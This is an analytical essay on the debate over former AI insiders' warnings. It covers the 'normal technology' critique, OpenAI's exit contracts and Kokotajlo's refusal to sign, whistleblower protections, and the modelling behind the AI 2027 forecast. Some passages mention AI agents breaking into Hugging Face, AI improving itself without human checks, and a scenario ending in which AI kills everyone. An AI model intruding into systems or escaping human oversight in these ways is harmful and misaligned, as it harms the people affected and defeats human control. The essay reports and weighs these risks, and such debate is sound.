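*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating these experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments tested how members of the public felt after seeing five headlines, and a survey respondent can rate every danger highly. Gebru's argument is most plausible for legislatures, which have limited time, and grantmakers, which have limited budgets, but nobody ran an experiment on either. The fieldwork also predates September 2026, when Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views and extinction led the news for days, which was far more exposure than the experiments provided.

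Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. They also argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The reaction to Coxon is some evidence that extinction can hold the public's attention, but it is too early to say whether the reaction will last.

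The founders' best answer is that some remedies serve both causes. An auditor with deep access to a company could look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and a company that has to prove its safety claims will find it harder to make false claims about anything else. But Gebru wants courts to hold companies liable under existing laws, and she says company chiefs are using fear to lobby for self-regulation instead. The voluntary safety standards that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, support her claim. Brundage's proposals would work against self-regulation, since third-party audits are meant to stop companies from assessing themselves.

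### The slow spread of AI

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor dispute the substance of the forecasts. In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They object to treating AI as a separate species, and they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

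Their framework has four stages. Researchers improve AI models, companies turn the models into products, early users try the products, and finally whole industries reorganise around them. The last stage is the slowest. The first factory owners to buy electric generators put them where the steam engine had stood and gained little. Owners took about 40 years to learn that electricity could carry power to any point on the floor, which let them rebuild factories around the assembly line. Narayanan told this story in a July 2026 keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, and said that for AI the reorganisation had barely begun, even in software.

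He also gave unreliability as a reason for the delay. His team tested models that three frontier developers had released over about two years, and measured reliability separately from accuracy. A reliable agent gives the same result each time, still works when its surroundings change slightly, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways people can repair. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks is useful if they are always the same tasks, but a hospital or bank has good reason to wait if the agent could fail unpredictably at any of them.

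This argument is about whether the forecast is true, and if it holds everywhere, *AI 2027* is a poor guide to policy. The founders' answer is in the scenario's plot, in which a company uses each AI agent to help build the next one. Most of the early events happen inside that company, so they don't depend on hospitals or banks reorganising first. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a post on the NeuroLogica blog, rates the full story unlikely but its elements individually plausible, and asks whether a 20-year delay would make anyone feel much better.

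Narayanan and Kapoor adjusted their position in response to this answer during 2026, or at least made it clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had explained why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* was hard to find. In the keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a possible cause. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced their own nonprofit, STABL, which will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think that some of the industry's strongest critics share a mistaken belief common among its chief executives, that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They want much more effort to go into making society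 resilient, with alignment as one defence among several.

Whether automating AI research would set off an intelligence explosion is still disputed. In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing by arguing that automation need not have that effect. AI already writes nearly all the code for many software teams, yet they ship products only moderately faster because people still decide what to build and are responsible for the result. His group had also found that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, but he left this out of his argument because the agents might soon improve. Superintelligence would also still have to wait for things outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials.

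METR's November assessment falls between the two positions. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two on earlier trends, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling the pace of improvement is a large effect for such a young technology, but not an explosion, and Narayanan would add that benchmark scores are not the same as useful results.

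The events of the summer showed that slow adoption, which the normal-technology argument relies on, protects people only from harms that require wide adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need any industry to reorganise first, and their poor reliability is little reassurance when an agent can keep trying after it fails. Narayanan wants governments to watch for a closed loop in which AI improves itself without human checks, which the founders also fear. He calls it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses.

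*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the normal-technology thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is the advertising argument applied to the sceptics, and it fails for the same reason. Readers may like a theory because it is comforting, but that has no bearing on how quickly factories or hospitals change.

### A single intellectual circle

Sceptics say that former insiders who give the same warning are closer to one witness than to several, because their careers overlap. Christiano, Barnes, Kokotajlo and Brundage all worked at OpenAI, METR started inside Christiano's centre, and people still move between these groups and the safety teams at Anthropic. Jacobin links the wider discussion to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to online forums where members trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability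 of catastrophe. Bender and colleagues describe a subculture that believes it is building a machine god.

Even if all the founders are honest, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests if their errors are correlated. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, their average forecast is as accurate as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) forecasters with unrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasters are equivalent to about 1.7 such forecasters. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation among the founders, but it is unlikely to be small for people who read the same essays and worked in the same building. There is also a selection effect, since researchers who saw no danger had less reason to leave and warn about it.

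The result of this calculation never falls below one, so a shared background can make agreement nearly worthless as confirmation, but it cannot make the shared view less likely than a single member's judgment would. The founders also do not rely on agreement alone. METR's time horizons come from tests, and critics can challenge the choice of tasks without considering the researchers' personal ties.

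People outside the circle provide better confirmation. The 2022 survey of machine learning researchers reached people with no connection to these organisations, and their typical estimate was 5 per cent. That supports the view that the danger deserves attention, but not Hubinger's higher figure or anyone's dates. Narayanan's concern about self-improvement without human checks may count for more, since he has spent two years arguing against the founders' picture of the future. The summer's break-ins also provided evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, so it is harder than it was before 2026 for a sceptic to say that the circle is only repeating its own thought experiments.

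### Rules that only large companies can meet

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Strict rules can protect companies that are already rich, because testing, paperwork and lawyers cost a small company almost as much as a large one. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post, when Baker appeared on the podcast Sacks co-hosts.

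Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn says Sacks poses a false choice between regulation and competition, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But a start-up that outgrows the exemptions faces the full cost of the rules just as it becomes able to challenge the leaders.

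The charge of self-interest does not fit Kokotajlo and Brundage, whose organisations would gain no market share if AI companies faced more paperwork. AVERI does not plan to sell audits as a business. The concern about the effects of regulation still applies to them, because an audit requirement costs a small developer just as much when its advocates mean well. Brundage therefore needs to say who would pay for the higher levels of assurance and at what company size they would begin.

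Gebru also uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but she thinks company chiefs spread fear to obtain weak rules that they police themselves, whereas Sacks thinks Anthropic does so to obtain strict ones. The events of 2026 fit her version better. September's standards were voluntary, and the heads of the largest companies signed them. When the government used compulsion in June, it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which hurt Anthropic. This does not clear Anthropic of the motive Sacks alleges, because a company can pursue a strategy that backfires. Sacks's charge also doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary. In the August exchange he described frontier AI as "too powerful to centralize", disagreeing with Amodei about who should control it.

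## What leaving cost the founders, and what it gained them

Suspicions about motive, like the one Sacks raised about Anthropic, are easier to test when the person giving the warning stands to lose money by it. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a contract that would have stopped him criticising the company, and he believed that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. How much his refusal proves about his motives depends on how that contract worked and on what he could have expected in return.

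### How the exit contracts worked

OpenAI has asked departing staff to promise lifelong silence since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The first people to leave had no shares to lose, because OpenAI was then only a nonprofit. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the threat to take away shares dated from 2019. Most of the public evidence comes from hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which Kelsey Piper described in a May 2024 Vox article that North County Cruisers reproduces.

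OpenAI's incorporation documents for the holding company that handled its employees' stakes required people who left to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units, OpenAI's version of shares. The documents also allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and to decide who could sell. Sam Altman signed them on 10 April 2023.

When somebody resigned, OpenAI sent a letter repeating the 60-day rule, together with the release. In a release, a departing employee normally gives up the right to sue. OpenAI's version added a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company. Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, signers also accepted unlimited personal liability for financial or reputational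 harm they later caused OpenAI. A contract usually requires each side to give the other something, and OpenAI offered employees shares they had already earned.

The company also pressed people to sign quickly, and most gave in. In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the original deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

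After one man declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his shares and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the share sales that a private company arranges for its staff. He would have kept his shares but been unable to sell them, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

The secrecy clause barred people who signed the agreement from describing it, so outsiders were most likely to learn of it from someone who had refused to sign.

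### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo explained his decision in a June 2024 statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. The paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made clear that he would lose his vested shares after 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided his freedom to speak was more important. He told the company he thought the policy was unethical, and it accepted his answer.

Kokotajlo valued the shares at roughly $1.7 million in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts them at about $2 million. A user called simeon_c had suggested on the forum LessWrong that donors compensate him. Kokotajlo estimated there that the shares made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, which at $1.7 million would have left the family with about $300,000 at most. He asked readers not to worry about his family. He wrote that he wanted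 to be able to criticise OpenAI in future but was not yet sure what he would say, that media attention scared him a little, and that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Piper published the documents, including incorporation papers signed by Altman and a termination letter signed by Kwon. The signatures do not prove that either man had read the clauses, since executives sign many documents that lawyers draft, but a chief executive is responsible for what he signs. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a 2025 court declaration, writing that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and his part in them (Fortune, 2025). By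 then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

After Piper's second article, OpenAI said it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. It also released former staff from the clause, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return. It told them that it had cancelled no vested units and would cancel none, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he had kept his shares. The lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who by then represented him without charge, has written of their "restoration", although by OpenAI's account it had never cancelled them.

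These changes still left OpenAI with some power over its former staff. Mowshowitz quotes a CNBC report that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell only $2 million of shares each, while current employees could sell $10 million. Some of the letters said only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the old agreements. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had signed such an agreement when she left, and she doubted that an email could change it, since it required a written change signed by both sides. OpenAI had released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from the promise not to criticise the company, but apparently not from the duty to keep that promise secret, so Schlatter asked for permission to mention it.

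### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI. Former employees Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name. The other six, four of whom still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his own employer, and had signed partly to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

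The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
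3. Let staff raise concerns in public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request caused most of the argument. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues sought her views on launches even though she might delay them. The letter is narrower than Achiam suggested, since it would have staff use an adequate anonymous channel first if one exists. But a company without such a channel would have to tolerate public disclosure, which gives it a reason to create one. Mowshowitz supported the first three requests but thought the fourth would do more harm than good. In his view, someone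 who sees a serious enough danger should break confidentiality and accept the consequences.

California has since made some of the letter's proposals law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and from punishing those who do. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

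The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover a forecaster on a governance team, as Kokotajlo was. The act also doesn't protect people who take their concerns to a newspaper or an outside research group, which could matter to the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 over their outside contacts.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with support from both parties. It would let employees and contractors complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and no employment contract could waive those rights. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to the authorities or to the employer, but not to the press. The bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

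### Leaving before and after vesting

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, so he lost them without having to refuse a contract. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months and that shares vest only after six. Axios does not report what the shares were worth.

Coxon kept his OpenAI shares. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but an OpenAI shareholder could gain from a warning that harmed only Anthropic. Since Coxon wants both companies to slow down, his shares probably gave him a reason to keep quiet.

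Axios contrasts him with earlier researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably" after their shares had vested, though it does not report what any of them held. Brundage spent six years at OpenAI, longer than a usual vesting schedule, so he had probably secured much of the equity he was promised early on. People who leave after vesting have less to give up, though this does not show that they are insincere.

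Even these people gave up future pay, which has become very large. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to financial projections described by Quartz. That average can hide wide differences between employees. But if Kokotajlo had stayed until the end of 2025 and received anything close to it, the pay he lost by leaving would have rivalled the $1.7 million in vested shares that made him famous, which OpenAI let him keep.

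By Leopold Aschenbrenner's account, which Mowshowitz summarises, OpenAI dismissed him just before shares worth nearly $1 million would have vested. The company offered him those shares if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Only the refusal is evidence of what he believed, because he did not choose to be dismissed. For the same reason, Timnit Gebru's lost pay is weak evidence of her sincerity if Google dismissed her, as she says it did.

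Companies can also change how much employees lose by leaving early. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI ended its vesting restriction for new hires in December 2025. A recruit who left OpenAI after four months would now presumably forfeit less than Coxon did at Anthropic.

### Sacrifice as evidence of belief

In economics, a costly signal is an action that requires a sacrifice and reveals something about the person who takes it. In 1973 Michael Spence used the idea to explain why employers might pay graduates more even if their studies had taught them nothing useful. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will finish a degree, so the degree is evidence of ability. For a signal to work, the sacrifice must be harder for people who lack the quality in question, not just large.

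Kokotajlo's refusal fits this pattern fairly well. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Someone who believes this has less use for retirement savings, and more use for the freedom to speak, than someone who expects an ordinary future. Giving up $1.7 million would therefore have been easier for Kokotajlo if he was sincere than if he was pretending.

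A hypothetical example shows how strongly a refusal to sign the contract could indicate sincerity. Suppose 1,000 departing researchers warn of danger, and 500 of them believe what they say. Most people sign whatever they think, so suppose only 10 per cent of the believers refuse, and 1 per cent of the others. Then 50 believers and 5 non-believers refuse, so 91 per cent of those who refuse are sincere, compared with 50 per cent of the whole group.

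The refusal says much less about whether the warning is true. Suppose a reader starts by giving the danger even odds of being real. Suppose also that 60 per cent of researchers would believe in it if it were real, and 40 per cent if it were not, because insiders see useful evidence but can share one another's mistakes. A warning from a sincere researcher then has a 60 per cent chance of being true, and one from an insincere researcher has a 40 per cent chance. For a researcher who refused to sign, the chance is

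0.91 × 60% + 0.09 × 40% ≈ 58%.

The refusal has made the reader 41 percentage points more confident that the researcher is sincere, but only 8 points more confident that the warning is true. Even a larger sacrifice could not raise the chance that the warning is true above 60 per cent, which is the chance if the researcher is certainly sincere. To be more confident than that, the reader would need better evidence about AI, or a reason to think that this researcher judges it better than others do. Sincere people can be wrong, as some followers of the American preacher William Miller were in 1844, when they left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October.

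Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI, but weaker evidence that he believed his own AGI forecasts. He objected to the policy on ethical grounds and wanted to stay free to criticise the company, and someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have refused for the same reasons.

Kokotajlo appears to have believed he was giving up the shares, and he wrote on LessWrong about "the equity I gave up". He may have had a legal claim to them, since Lessig told Gazetteer SF in June 2024 that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to obtain a signature. But Lessig offered his help only after Vox had published its story. Even if Kokotajlo had seen a one-in-three chance of keeping the shares, he would have been accepting an expected loss of more than $1.1 million.

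The simeon_c proposal would compensate people who refuse such contracts. If donors promised to cover the loss, more people would be able to speak, but the public could infer less about their beliefs from their refusals. I think donors should accept that trade-off, because outsiders need facts about AI companies more than proof that the people supplying those facts are sincere.

### What the founders gained

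Kokotajlo became famous partly for what he was willing to lose. In September 2024 TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI, and its profile opens with his resignation and his refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The refusal also raised his standing among people who work on AI safety. One commenter on LessWrong argued that signing such an agreement with a leading AI company should probably disqualify a person from leading work in the field, especially on policy. By that standard, Kokotajlo remained eligible for the kind of job he later created. Such a reputation also helps an organisation find staff and donors.

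Leaving also let Kokotajlo take his concerns to a larger audience. In 2023, while still an employee, he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more effort guarding against AI's risks. He says that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. After he left, confidentiality still limited what he could say publicly. Gazetteer SF describes him struggling on a podcast to give specific examples of recklessness at OpenAI.

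Salary is the least likely reason the founders chose nonprofit work. A small charity is very unlikely to match OpenAI's stock awards, and people who mainly wanted money had better options at rival companies or in finance, where Aschenbrenner went. American charities report their senior officers' pay in annual tax filings, so readers can check what the founders earn.

A desire for importance is harder to rule out, since many people would give up money for fame. But when Kokotajlo made his choice, he had no example of a refusal that had made somebody famous, because OpenAI's secrecy had kept the contracts out of the news. Coxon had such an example by 2026, so the same sacrifice is now somewhat weaker evidence against that motive than it was in 2024. Still, Coxon's resignation post had already drawn more than 115 million views when Axios reported that he had given up his shares, so the sacrifice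 can hardly explain the attention.

A founder known for a warning may also have something to lose by changing his mind. An organisation built around the expectation of rapid AI progress could lose readers and donors if its leader decided that progress would be slow. A sacrifice in 2024 cannot show how he will respond to that pressure years later. In late 2025, Kokotajlo changed his expected date for AGI to a later one, at some risk of embarrassment, which is better evidence of how he handles that pressure than the refusal is.

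### The shares they still hold

Former employees who keep their shares profit if the company does well, even if they criticise it. Piper reported that OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024, and a share sale in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion. If Kokotajlo still has the shares he nearly lost, they have probably made him much richer. This creates a conflict of interest, because his warnings may reduce his wealth if they lead to strict rules, or increase it if fear attracts investors, as some critics believe.

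A company also has power over former employees who need its permission to sell their shares. They may soften their criticism to avoid exclusion from the next tender offer, so holding shares could make them less alarming in public than they are in private.

Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares in 2023 to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. The shares later rose in value, so the sale probably cost her a good deal, but it attracted far less attention than Kokotajlo's refusal. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that the possible loss of money had never affected her decisions. She thought researchers held back criticism less because of money than because of confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and a wish to remain neutral experts.

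Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) in July that he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not yet legally sell. He had just advised former colleagues to sell theirs if they could, because he thought leading AI companies were overvalued and the share price could fall by half after a stock market listing. This advice went against his own financial interest, so owning shares evidently does not always stop people from criticising a company. Founders who cannot sell their shares, or do not want to, could at least publish what they own so that readers can judge how it might bias them.

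## How the AI 2027 forecast was made, and where critics attacked it

Outsiders can examine the reasoning behind Kokotajlo's best-known forecast, because the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* in April 2025 with five research supplements and the code for its simulations. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI race. By March 2027 OpenBrain has AI that writes code better than its best engineers. The company uses many copies of this AI to do AI research, and by December it has superintelligence. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. The story has two endings, and AI kills everyone in one of them.

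The scenario has five authors: Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean (then studying computer science at Harvard) and Scott Alexander (who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten). In his blog post *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says he volunteered part-time as a writer and publicist, and he takes no credit for the forecast. Kokotajlo, the only former insider among the five, is not an author of the supplement that estimates when the crucial AI will arrive. Lifland wrote it with Nikola Jurkovic, a part-time intern at METR, and FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters.

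### How the team settled on 2027

The team developed the story partly through tabletop exercises, or war games. *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough* cites the team's account of running roughly 25 of these exercises and getting feedback from more than 100 people. One author later said that almost none of the reviewers had looked at the supplement that estimated dates, and guessed that the team had put about 5 per cent as much work into it as into the story.

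Kokotajlo says that the team built its models and wrote the story in parallel, revising both for months. The estimates of computing power went straight into the story, while the model of dates served mostly as a check that 2027 was plausible. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". By Kokotajlo's account, that description fits the computing estimates better than the date.

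Kokotajlo chose 2027 because it was his median forecast for AGI when the project began. By publication his median had moved to 2028, a change Lifland attributes largely to the team's own modelling. But 2027 was still his mode, the year he thought most likely. For example, a forecaster can give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still expect the event to come later. The team considered moving the story back a year, but decided it would take a lot of work and change none of the lessons.

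Lifland's median was 2030, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The authors disclosed in the site's first footnote that their medians were later than 2027. Many readers still took the year in the title as the prediction, and in November 2025 the team added a plainer note to prevent misunderstandings.

### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

The story's first turning point is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive.

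The simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend. In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since 2024, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people timed on them were not the very best experts. Lifland was extremely unsure of this figure and gave a range from one month to 1,200 years.

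The forecasters allowed about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about a month because companies have better models than they release. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. The simulation randomly drew a value for each uncertain input, calculated a date, and repeated this thousands of times to produce a range of dates.

The second method, which Lifland trusts more, starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human score on five of them, then added the time needed to close the gaps between the test and real work. The table gives their median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024.

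| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of these medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

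FutureSearch expected a much longer wait after RE-Bench than its co-authors did. They differed most on work without ready-made tests, where an AI gets only a vague description of what people want. FutureSearch doubted that AI would soon plan as well as people when feedback is hard to get, and pointed out that an AI inside a company would have to weigh the changing wishes of dozens of colleagues.

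No data could settle the estimates, because they concerned AI that did not yet exist. Lifland arrived at six months by multiplying three guessed ranges, using OpenAI's o3-mini for the arithmetic. Jurkovic called the corresponding figure mostly an intuitive guess.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that this kind of forecast has a poor record because researchers find new gaps after closing the old ones. One of the scenario's authors replied that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that solving them would fall far short of superhuman coding. The "anything else" row is meant to cover undiscovered gaps, and FutureSearch again allowed far more time for these than Lifland or Jurkovic did.

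The two methods gave these median years for a superhuman coder. The last row adds each forecaster's judgement about events outside the models.

| Forecast in April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Adding up the gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Everything considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explains that it added the last year because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and companies might have setbacks or put other products first. It gave an 80 per cent chance that the milestone would fall between 2027 and some time after 2050. Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's estimates in the second row differ by five years even though both used the same method, so the choice of inputs matters a lot.

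### From coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and ask how soon superintelligence would follow. They also assume that companies don't increase the computing power they use for training, so all the progress comes from better software. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI and how many times faster AI would make the work.

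| Milestone | Research speed, compared with humans alone | Time humans alone would need for the next step | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

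In the forecast, a superhuman AI researcher can do everything the best human researcher can, 30 times faster and in many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder already meets this standard. Otherwise, they expect that people would need about four years to get there without AI's help. AI would speed up this work 5-fold at first and 25-fold by the end. At a typical speed-up of 11, the four years shrink to about four months. Small errors in the speed-ups therefore matter a great deal, and the 80 per cent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

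The speed-up of 5 is much lower than the gain in coding, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 100, because experiments still take time to run on scarce chips and people still have to choose which ones to run. A company with superhuman coders could save some of that time by catching bugs early, running smaller experiments and giving its best project more chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the size of each saving, multiplied the guesses to get 5.8, and rounded down to 5.

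For the superhuman researcher, a similar breakdown gave a speed-up of 417, which the forecasters set aside because it "feels too high". Two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24, and the forecasters were surprised by how well these agreed. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

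Kokotajlo and Lifland asked the eight friends how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. By definition, a superintelligent researcher is two of these median-to-best jumps beyond a superhuman one, so the factor of 3.25 applies twice. That multiplies the speed-up by about 10, from 25 times to 250. If the friends had answered 2 instead of 3.25, the speed-up would have been only 100 times.

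The main dispute about this stage is over what economists call *r*, the number of times the value of AI's research labour doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The forecast implies an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model inspired much of the method, guessed 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group, argue that *r* is probably near or below 1 because research also depends on data and on chips for experiments.

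Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Davidson mostly measures how little computing power new software needs to match old results, which misses abilities that older methods could not have produced however much they used. This is reasonable, but they concede that their disagreement with him is largely a matter of intuition. Critics have said much less about this part of the forecast than about the date of the superhuman coder, although one of the authors considers it more important.

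### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known technical attack came in June 2025, when a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique concentrated on the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland had given a 45 per cent chance, and Jurkovic a 40 per cent chance, that the curve would grow faster than exponentially even before AI sped up research. In that case, each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

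The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, whether it started at 15 minutes or at a tiny fraction of a second. The next table shows how long AI would take to reach Lifland's threshold of ten working years, ignoring any help AI gives to research.

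| | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months | 234 months |
| Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last | 37 months | 45 months |

Cutting the length of task the AI can do at the start by a factor of 60 billion, to 15 nanoseconds, delays its arrival by more than 13 years on the ordinary exponential curve but by only eight months on the faster one. When a Reddit user, mambo-12345, tried that starting point in the team's own code, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the other curves took much longer to reach that level.

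The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, argued that doublings become easier as AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also assume a longer first doubling. Under that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling, which removes the absurd result.

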